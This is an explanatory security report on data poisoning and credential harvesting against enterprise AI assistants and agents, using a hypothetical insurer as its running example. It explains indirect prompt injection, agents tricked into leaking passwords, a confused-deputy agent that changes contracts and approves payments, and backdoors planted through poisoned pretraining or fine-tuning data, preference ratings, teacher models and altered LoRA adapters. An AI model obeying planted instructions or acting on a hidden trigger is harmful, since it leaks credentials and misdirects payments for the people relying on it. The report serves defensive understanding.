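# Data Poisoning and Credential Harvesting in Enterprise AI Systems

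## How company AI systems take in data and hold credentials

Data poisoning and credential harvesting are two kinds of attack on the AI systems that companies use. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting data that an AI system learns from or retrieves, so that the system behaves as the attacker wants. Credential harvesting means collecting other people's credentials, usually many at a time, for later use or sale. A credential is anything that proves identity or grants access to a system, such as a password. Either attack can happen without the other, but this report covers them together because a company's AI assistant often takes in text from many people, including strangers, while holding credentials for the company's other systems.

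An insurer might use an AI assistant to help process claims. A customer emails to report a burst pipe and attaches a plumber's estimate. The assistant reads the email, finds the relevant clauses in the policy documents, queries the customer database to check that the cover is in force, and drafts a payment for a claims handler to approve. This small task requires a language model, a document index, connections to several other systems and at least half a dozen secrets.

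### Passwords, tokens, keys and service accounts

The claims handler signs in with a password. A program given the same password could do everything the handler can do, and the handler could stop it only by changing the password. OAuth, a standard for delegating access, gives the program a token instead. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes the exchange: the application asks the owner of the data for permission, trades that permission for an access token at an authorization server, and presents the token with each later request. The token has a scope and a lifetime. The insurer can therefore let its assistant read the claims mailbox, and do nothing else there, without giving it anyone's password.

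These are "bearer" tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it without further proof. The sample token in the standard expires after 3,600 seconds (one hour), which limits its value to a thief. But the same sample reply includes a refresh token, which the application can exchange for new access tokens, so a thief who takes both can keep access for longer than an hour.

An API key is a cruder credential, a secret string that a program presents to use a service. It often stays valid until someone revokes it. The insurer has one for the company that supplies its language model. Some keys do little more than identify the account to bill. Others let anyone who holds them, including a thief, act as the account behind them, and Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* advises against most production use of those. A program sends such a key with each request, so it may end up in a log,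 and the audit record does not show which user was acting.

The account behind such a key is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. According to Google Cloud, it has no password and nobody can sign in to it through a browser. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* explains that a program authenticated as a service account can access everything the account can, even if its task requires much less. The program proves its identity either with short-lived credentials, which the cloud platform can supply automatically, or with a key that someone has to create and protect.

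### What the model learns from

An AI developer built the insurer's language model, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) may need 11 trillion tokens of text to make the best use of the computing power. These tokens are fragments of words, unrelated to access tokens. That is too much text to commission, so developers scrape much of it from the internet, and anyone who can publish a web page can contribute. Pretraining uses none of the insurer's credentials. The insurer's API key lets it use the finished model but gives it no control over the training text.

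The insurer can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In this case, the examples are several thousand past claims and the handlers' decisions on them. The handlers, the data team and any contractor who cleans or labels the data can write to it. Customers can too, though less obviously, because the files contain their letters. The insurer uses a service account to read the claims archive and an API key to submit the training job to the provider.

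Many companies skip this work and download a model that somebody else has fine-tuned. They then depend on the supplier's data and on the supplier not having altered the model itself. NIST treats such alteration as a separate attack called model poisoning.

### Documents, tools and the agent

The insurer uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to give the assistant the current policy wording, because the wording changes every year and training is poorly suited to teaching it. The insurer's software indexes the policy documents and the claims manual in advance. When a claim arrives, the software searches the index for relevant passages and places them in the model's input next to the question. The model doesn't need retraining, so an edit to the manual takes effect as soon as the index is updated. Every employee with editing rights on the shared drive can change this data. If the index also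 covers old correspondence, every past claimant has contributed text to it too. The indexing software reads the drive through a service account, which can probably open more files than most employees can because it has to cover the whole collection.

The assistant is also an agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. NIST describes a loop in which the model's output names an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input to inform the next choice. For the burst pipe, the assistant calls a mail tool, then document search, then the customer database, then the payment system. Nearly everything these tools return is text that somebody wrote. Anyone with the insurer's email address can write to the mailbox. Staff can write to the customer database, and so can customers if the website lets them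 update their own details. The assistant uses an OAuth token for the mailbox, a service account for the database, and a separate API key for the payment system.

Companies can easily forget that tool suppliers also write text the model reads. Suppliers write the tool descriptions, which the model partly relies on to choose among tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate guidance that six national cyber agencies published in May 2026, warns that misleading descriptions make agents choose tools unreliably, and that agents pick persuasively described tools more often.

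### Connectors and gateways

Until recently a developer had to write a separate connector for each of these tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for how language models communicate with outside systems. The assistant reaches each tool through a small program called an MCP server, sending it requests that name the tool and supply the arguments, such as a customer number. The project reports close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

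Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Where developers implement it, a server reached over the web should use a flow built on OAuth, and a server on the same machine should take its credentials from its environment, the settings it was started with. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server from passing on a token it has received, so if the insurer's database server calls another service, it needs a separate token for that service. This rule keeps tokens from working where they weren't meant to, but each extra connection adds another secret to store. MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in the US non-profit's catalogue of attack techniques, notes that developers often keep such secrets in ordinary configuration files for convenience.

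A company may place an AI gateway between the assistant and the model. The gateway is a server that passes the company's requests to several AI providers and stores the keys for all of them. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, part of the manual for an open-source gateway, describes how an administrator uses a master key to create "virtual keys" for teams and applications, each with its own spending limit and list of permitted models. The claims assistant then needs only a virtual key, and losing it would harm the insurer less than losing the provider's key.

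The gateway itself becomes a target for theft. LiteLLM's *Self-Hosted Security & Encryption FAQ* states that the software encrypts providers' keys in its database but leaves logged requests, responses and cached prompts in plain text. At the insurer, that text would include customers' emails and any password a colleague once pasted into a question. The encryption relies on a separate secret that the operator is supposed to set. If the operator does not set it, the software uses the master key instead, and a thief with that key and a copy of the database can recover every provider key in it.

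### What each attack requires

Poisoning requires a way to write to data the system relies on. NIST limits the term "data poisoning" to attacks that use "training data control", the ability to insert or change training examples. It separates this from "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that a model takes in while running. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* extends the word to retrieved documents. The wider usage suits a company better, since a falsified claims manual and a falsified training set can produce the same wrong payment. The manual is easier to fix, because an editor can correct it in minutes, while a model may need retraining.

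The planted text may contain false facts or instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an AI system will read, so that the system obeys the attacker instead of its user. This overlaps with poisoning, and a page of instructions planted in the document index is an example of both. A wrong excess figure in the manual is poisoning but not injection, because it contains no instructions. An email with instructions for the assistant is injection even if the assistant reads it once and never stores it.

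To harvest credentials, the attacker has to read or intercept them, perhaps by opening a configuration file, copying a log or capturing a token in transit. None of this involves changing the insurer's data, and much of it would work just as well if the insurer had no language model.

Planted content can make an agent reveal a secret. Suppose one engineer at the insurer once sent another a database password, and the message is now in the document index. MITRE's *RAG Credential Harvesting* covers this case, and its *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* adds the mailboxes, code repositories and shared drives that an agent can search. An employee with access to the assistant could ask for the password. An outsider without access could send a claim containing instructions, which may lead the assistant to search for passwords and copy them into its reply.

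How much an agent can disclose depends on what reaches the model's input. If the connector attaches the database credential outside the model, the model never receives it and cannot repeat it. An agent that can open files on its own machine is more exposed, because developers tend to leave keys in those files.

Stolen credentials can also lead to data poisoning, because some give write access to trusted data. A thief whose token allows editing on the shared drive can raise the sum in the manual below which a claim needs no inspection, and the assistant will apply the new figure to every claim that follows. Requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the server that receives them, according to Model Context Protocol, so the manual's revision history would show an ordinary edit from an authorised account. A thief with a read-only token could copy the manual but not alter it. A thief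 with the master key to a LiteLLM gateway could even change which model answers the assistant's requests, because LiteLLM lets an administrator map one model's name onto another model.

An outsider who combined the two attacks could start with only the claims department's email address, extract a password, use it to enter the shared drive and rewrite the insurer's rules.

### The confused deputy

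An attacker may not need to take a credential if they can get the program that holds it to use it on their behalf. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program that someone with less privilege misuses.

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy about an accident at a company that sold computing time. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, using a permission the user did not have. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and its user's, and no way to specify which one should apply.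 The code had been correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission.

The six agencies' guidance describes a hypothetical organisation that uses an AI agent to handle procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. For convenience, the organisation grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and it reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and, through carefully worded requests, uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs show a trusted agent apparently doing its job, which delays discovery. The attacker doesn't have to break into the financial system because the organisation has already given the agent access to it. This is why the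 Australian Signals Directorate and its partners put such weight on least privilege, the rule that each program gets only the access its task requires.

Hardy's fix for his compiler was to make it present a specific authority for each file it writes, so that the user's request can draw only on the user's rights. There is no obvious way to apply this fix to a language model, because instructions and data arrive in one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls these models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it. Ordinary software around the model has to keep each party's privileges separate. David C recommends that while a model processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

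The insurer would find this rule awkward to follow because the assistant's service account can open the entire customer database. A customer has no right to search other customers' records, so the assistant should have no such right while handling that customer's email. The payment step is safer because the assistant only drafts the payment and a person approves it. But this helps only if the claims handler opens the plumber's estimate instead of relying on the assistant's summary.

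## Poisoning the public text used to train language models

To poison the public text used to train the insurer's language model, an outsider has to get documents into the training set, and those documents have to change how the finished model behaves. Until 2025, researchers generally assumed that a few bad documents would have no effect in a large enough training set. Experiments since then suggest that this is wrong, at least for simple behaviours. The evidence on more harmful behaviours is mixed.

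### How a planted document becomes a backdoor

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages fetched automatically by programs called crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual next steps. Software extracts the main text from each page, identifies its language, applies rules meant to catch junk, and removes near-duplicates. The rules mostly test form, so a fluent page full of errors can pass.

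Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to make the token that actually came next in the text more likely. An attacker can exploit this by publishing documents in which the same kind of output always follows a trigger, typically a string that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. Each of these documents strengthens the link between the trigger and the output, and ordinary documents do little to weaken it because they rarely contain the trigger. The result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains the trigger. Routine tests are likely to miss it because the model otherwise behaves normally.

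### The 250-document experiment

Earlier pretraining experiments gave the attacker a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, more than most attackers could plausibly supply. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

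The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the bigger models saw proportionally more clean text. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text to separate the effects of model size and data size. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained a model on every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

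Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

To measure this, the team gave each model 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was visibly degraded at that level.

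One hundred documents did not reliably backdoor any of the models, but 250 worked at every model size. The last column below gives approximate values from the charts in Anthropic's own account of the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share held by 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
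| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The largest model was trained on almost 22 times as much text as the smallest, yet the poison worked at least as well on it. With 500 poisoned documents, all four model sizes showed similar rises, between about 355 and 460. The backdoor also tended to appear after a similar number of poisoned documents, whatever the model's size. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, the steep climb began after about 100 to 125.

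The poisoned text made up only 0.00016% of the largest training set's 260 billion tokens, which is 416,000 tokens, or about 1,700 per document. The paper's unrounded average is 1,680, more than the recipe would produce, perhaps because random text breaks into more tokens under a different tokenizer. If the attack had required the same share of the largest training set as of the smallest, 0.0035%, it would have taken about 9.1 million tokens, or 5,400 documents.

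Souly and colleagues then checked whether something other than the number of poisoned examples might explain the result. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published version saved halfway through its original training. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The team varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

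The attack became less efficient when the researchers packed many poisoned examples into one batch, the group of examples the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. The stage of training made little difference. Four batches of 1,024 poisoned examples were enough whether the researchers started from an early, middle or nearly final version of Pythia, although that is much more poisoned data than 250 documents. The backdoored model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard benchmarks.

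The German backdoor faded slowly when Pythia was trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The speed depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, but three runs are too few to show a pattern. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, a stand-in for the training that developers use to make models safe. The attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model did what the attacker intended, dropped almost to zero. However, these examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't write such examples.

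The main result has two limits. First, gibberish is only a nuisance, and it is about the easiest behaviour to plant because the model only has to stop producing coherent text. Second, 13 billion parameters is small for 2026, a fortieth of the size of the model in NIST's example. In that model's training data of 11 trillion tokens, 250 such documents would account for about one token in 26 million, and it is unknown whether 250 would still be enough at that scale.

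### Getting documents past selection

Needing few poisoned documents helps an attacker only if they can get those documents into the training set. Anthropic argues that getting them in was always the main obstacle, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

The best-known work on this obstacle is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2023. They described two attacks. The first exploits image datasets that are lists of web addresses with captions, from which each developer downloads the images separately. When the owner of a listed domain lets the registration lapse, anyone can buy it and serve different content from the same address. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, an attacker could have spent about $60 on enough expired domains to poison 0.01% (about 40,000) of the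 roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M.

The other method is to edit a Wikipedia article just before Wikipedia copies it into a snapshot. Wikipedia publishes these snapshots on a predictable schedule, and developers train models on them. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a well-timed edit needs to last only minutes, and the snapshot keeps the false version after a volunteer has corrected the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way. Souly and colleagues estimated that this would be roughly 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, which is far more than 250 documents.

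But Wikipedia is a small part of the web, and neither route shows what happens to text scattered over ordinary sites. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied comment sections, where an attacker can add text to a page without owning it. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in the saved copies with planted text averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the open tools behind Dolma 3, a newer version of the dataset.

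Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, but the filters kept only 5.5% of the pages. Rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8% of the pages, language checks passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages that passed both. The chance that a planted comment on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training set is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

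At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final set has to try about 190,000 pages. But most of the failures are pages with no comment section, which an attacker can skip. On pages that have one, about 4% of planted comments survive, so the attacker would need to plant roughly 6,300. Automated posting could produce that many, but some sites would reject them because they require a login or block spam. The large AI companies may also use different crawlers and filters from the public ones.

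Graf and colleagues also found that advertisements are a poor way to plant text on other people's pages, because the words usually load after the page itself and never reach the archived copy. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before training. This rewriting removed the signal from gibberish documents of the kind that Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of planted opinions kept their meaning. Gibberish, the easiest poison to teach a model, may therefore be among the easiest to remove.

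### More harmful behaviour, and whether it survives

For a company that runs AI agents, the more worrying backdoor is one that makes the agent act. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. Such a program could do anything the agent's account is allowed to do, which on many machines includes opening the configuration files where developers leave keys. An attacker could therefore steal a company's credentials by poisoning public text, without sending the company anything.

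The team trained three models, of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. It then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data, in three stages: fine-tuning on example tasks, training on human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for completing tasks. None of the stages removed the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter agent, the attack success rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The agents almost never produced the harmful command without the trigger, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests.

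The 92.7% figure counts a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries, and a chance of about 8% per try would be enough to reach it. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times. The figure was also measured with a trigger that occurs naturally in some users' requests. With a rare string that the attacker has to place in the agent's input, the rate was 10.5%.

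The number of documents was also large, since a 0.1% share meant about 500,000 of them. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the effect was faint even with ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish. The fixed-number finding may also hold for harmful actions, but the number needed is probably much higher.

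The backdoor was more effective in larger models. With the naturally occurring trigger, its final success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues think larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. If so, today's much larger models could be more vulnerable, though experiments on models of this size are not enough to show it.

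Planted opinions showed the opposite pattern. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models assigned the favourable statement a higher probability. In the largest model, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised that share from 52.5% to 63.7%. After fine-tuning on clean data, the share was 53.6% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the unpoisoned one. At the highest poisoning rate, 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

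These results don't necessarily conflict. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations changes how a model answers ordinary questions, such as a comparison of two aircraft makers. A backdoor may survive because the clean examples never contain its trigger. That would also explain why Souly and colleagues removed the German backdoor so easily when they trained the model against it. Hu and colleagues list that study among those whose backdoors survived later training, but the backdoor did not survive the study's own fine-tuning test.

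False facts can do harm without any trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, by Alber, Yang and colleagues (Nature Medicine, 2025), reports that replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation made the model more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital choosing between them by benchmark score would have had no warning. Although 0.001% is small, it is about six times the share that 250 documents made up of the largest model's training data in the gibberish experiment. Because the researchers set the amount of poison as a share of the training data, their result does not show whether a fixed number of false articles would work on a bigger model.

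### Poison Fountain

Some people now poison training data openly, as a protest. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to add hidden links that lead AI crawlers to a practically endless supply of bad data. Its stated aim is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which its organizers regard as a threat to humanity (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). An anonymous source told the technology site The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies and that the data consists of computer code containing logic errors and other bugs.

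The project's data is as bad as promised, and public filters accept most of it. Zhang and colleagues checked samples of the project's code by hand and found invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic in 66.5% of them. An open filtering pipeline for code still accepted 93.6% of the project's code, compared with 95.0% of real code. They also examined tarpits, tools that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Similar filtering accepted only 16.4% of tarpit text at first, but 91.9% after the researchers added a full stop to each paragraph.

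Some of this material has already reached Common Crawl, where Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three addresses where people were running such tools. One page also appeared in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset, but it came from a tarpit called Nepenthes and dated from early 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. The study traced the text only as far as datasets, so it offers no evidence that the project has made any model worse. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes an AI search summary that repeated a hoax about a public figure's death, but this isn't evidence of damage to a model either, because such a summary can draw on pages found at the time of the search.

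The 250-document finding supports Poison Fountain less than it might seem to, because that attack taught one narrow response to one trigger, whereas Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this general kind of damage by corrupting a share of the training tokens at random and measuring perplexity on clean text. Their results fit Δ ≈ C·εᵃ, where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

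The damage therefore depends on the poisoned share of the training data, so adding clean text reduces it. A simple argument suggests that the exponent a should be 2. A little poison shifts the model's parameters in proportion to ε, but a well-trained model is near a minimum of the loss, where small shifts barely raise it, so the loss grows only with the square of ε. Halving the poisoned share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to the large amount of information that rare examples carry. Either way, Poison Fountain would have to supply a noticeable fraction of all the code that developers collect, and 564 documents in an archive of billions of pages is far less than that.

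## Poisoning fine-tuning data and downloadable models

A company's own training data is easier to poison than the web because there is far less of it and outsiders already contribute to it. The insurer fine-tunes its model on several thousand past claims. A fraudster can plant fifty examples by filing claims, and if the set holds 5,000, those make up 1% of it. Other companies train on customer support tickets, user ratings of answers, examples from contractors, or text generated by another model. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of poisoning web pages.

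An attacker can also leave the company's data alone and tamper with a model that the company will download.

### Changed labels

The simplest poison is a wrong label. Suppose the insurer also runs a fraud classifier, a small model that gives each claim a score from 0 to 100. The insurer investigates every claim at or above a threshold, and it picks the threshold that would have made the fewest mistakes on past claims. A mistake is either a fraudulent claim below the threshold or a genuine claim at or above it. Leaving aside the low scores, the past claims look like this:

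| Score | Labelled fraudulent | Labelled genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | 20 | 80 |
| 70–79 | 55 | 45 |
| 80–89 | 80 | 20 |
| 90–100 | 95 | 5 |

With a threshold of 70, the insurer misses 20 frauds and investigates 70 genuine claimants, for a total of 90 mistakes. With a threshold of 80 it makes 100 mistakes, so it chooses 70. Suppose somebody then relabels six of the frauds in the 70–79 band as genuine. The insurer now appears to make 96 mistakes at 70 and only 94 at 80, so it moves the threshold to 80. It then pays every claim in the 70s without investigation, although more than half of them are fraudulent.

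Changing six labels out of 400 was enough because those claims were close to the threshold. The same six changes in the 90–100 band would have added six mistakes to every possible threshold and left the choice the same, so the attacker needs some idea of where the threshold is. A dishonest claims handler could make the changes by closing six cases as genuine. An outsider might not have to edit any labels. If the insurer records every claim it pays as genuine, each fraudulent claim it pays becomes a wrong label in the next training set.

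A real classifier would be more complicated, because it learns the scores from the same labels and because most insurers would consider a missed fraud worse than a wasted investigation.

### Conversations that carry a trigger

A language model usually learns from example conversations instead of labels. To plant a backdoor, the attacker writes requests that contain a trigger and pairs each one with the answer they want. At the insurer, the trigger could be a repair firm's name and the answer always approval. In 2023, Wan and colleagues showed that as few as 100 such examples could make a language model treat a chosen phrase as negative.

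The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as it did in pretraining. The team took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, and tried to make it answer harmful questions whenever a three-word trigger followed them. Each dataset mixed ordinary instructions with two equal groups of harmful questions. In one group, the questions included the trigger and the answers were harmful. In the other, the questions had no trigger and the answers were refusals, which taught the model to hide the behaviour when the trigger was absent.

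Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made almost no difference. The team fitted a formula to the results:

ASR ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here ASR is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Increasing n a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000, multiplies its logarithm by 5/3. To keep the success rate the same, 0.86^β must fall to 3/5 of its former value, which takes only three or four more poisoned examples. The formula is only a guide to the trend. The team warns that other formulas could fit as well, and this one can never exceed 86%, while one of the poisoned models reached 96%.

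The team repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, using the English-to-German backdoor from its Pythia tests. The backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each example moves the parameters, and when the team cut it to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

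The Llama model that reached 96% was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It refused every harmful question without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar but incorrect trigger. A company that used standard test scores to choose between this model and one fine-tuned on the same amount of clean data would have picked the poisoned one. On a set of easy science questions, the original model got 95% right, the poisoned model 75%, and the model fine-tuned on clean data only 50%. The team suspects that the poisoned model outscored the clean one because its training data was more varied.

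Other tests also give defenders little evidence of poisoning. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares poisoned models with cleanly fine-tuned ones. Accuracy barely changed on three common benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the changes ranged from −7.5 to +10 points, so some of the poison's side effects looked like improvements.

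Smaller models with narrow jobs are vulnerable too. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier that detects prompt injection. Twenty-five poisoned examples, 4.2% of a set of about 600, were enough to saturate the backdoor, meaning that more poison added nothing, and the model stayed accurate on clean inputs. The trigger used in training was a reference to one RFC, a numbered document that defines an internet standard, but the model reacted to a reference to any RFC. This wider trigger makes the backdoor easier to set off and also easier to discover by accident.

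### Preference ratings

Developers also train models on comparisons, in which people choose the better of two answers to the same request. A separate reward model learns from these choices to score answers the way people would, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. In the usual formulation, the first answer's score minus the second's is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first to the second.

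Suppose the insurer asks 100 customers to compare a careful answer about their cover with a reckless one that promises payment, and 60 prefer the careful answer. Its lead is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Someone then uses 50 fake accounts to vote for the reckless answer. The count becomes 60 to 90 and the lead falls to ln(60/90), or about −0.41, so training pushes the assistant towards promising payment. If the fake accounts vote this way only when the request contains a certain phrase, the reward model learns to score reckless answers higher only when that phrase appears, which creates a backdoor.

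Poisoned ratings work indirectly, because they have to change the reward model enough for it to change the language model. Rando and Tramèr demonstrated such attacks in 2023, and Fu and colleagues built a benchmark for them in 2024. According to Souly and colleagues, neither team tested how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data. It is therefore unclear whether a fixed number of bad ratings would be enough in a large dataset, as a fixed number of bad conversations seems to be.

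### Data from a compromised model

Companies often have a large "teacher" model write the training examples for a smaller, cheaper "student". If an attacker has compromised the teacher, its examples can pass on behaviour the attacker planted, without the attacker needing access to the student's data. Reviewers may notice the behaviour if it is visible in the text, as insecure code would be.

Poison in fine-tuning data may not be visible. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues tested whether a trait can pass through data that looks unrelated to it. They instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only plain numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on about 10,000 of the lists. This copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Lists from a copy without the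 instruction had no such effect.

The trait generally did not pass between models built on different base models, probably because the numbers reflect quirks in one set of parameters. A company can therefore lower the risk by generating its data with a model from a different family than the one it is training. A preference for owls is also very different from a backdoor with a chosen trigger. But the experiment suggests that reading generated data is not enough to show it is safe.

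### Altered models for download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. Anyone can also change the weights and publish the result, typically on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. An attacker can download a popular model, train a backdoor into it and upload it as an improved version. A downloaded model's files can also contain ordinary malware, but a backdoor needs no malicious code because it exists only in the weights, which are numbers.

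Most people who fine-tune models at home or in small companies use a shortcut called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), and attackers can use it too. LoRA leaves each original table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables, giving W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold only 32,000. People share these additions, called adapters, as small separate files. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) describes a backdoored adapter for a model with half a billion parameters. The adapter contained 8.8 million numbers, took up 35 megabytes and took about six minutes to train on a consumer graphics card. Companies scan programs for viruses before running them, but Red Hat says nobody does this for adapters.

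Some models are popular because someone has altered them. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes the security company ProjectDiscovery on "abliterated" models. Their publishers remove the model's ability to refuse requests by finding the direction in the weights that produces refusals and subtracting it. According to *Ghost Hunt* by Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026), more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Every abliterated model differs from the original by design, so a difference in the weights doesn't indicate a backdoor.

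In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear showed how little such tampering can cost. She teaches cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and is a security advocate at the software security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). In the fullest published account of her test, *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) reports that it took about an hour and cost less than $100. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model to write code in a different but harmless style. The model kept to the new style even when she explicitly told it to switch back. She then used ten training examples to teach it to write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The model regularly produced the flaw, including for new requests and in subject areas the examples had not covered. Larger models were easier to change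 than small ones.

Ten examples are far fewer than the 50 to 90 that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed, but the two results are hard to compare. Antipov names neither the model nor a trigger, and gives no success rate beyond "regularly". If the flaw appeared in all of the model's code, Paxton-Fear's task was easier, because the model did not have to learn to insert it only when a trigger was present. Such a flaw would also be easier to catch in a review.

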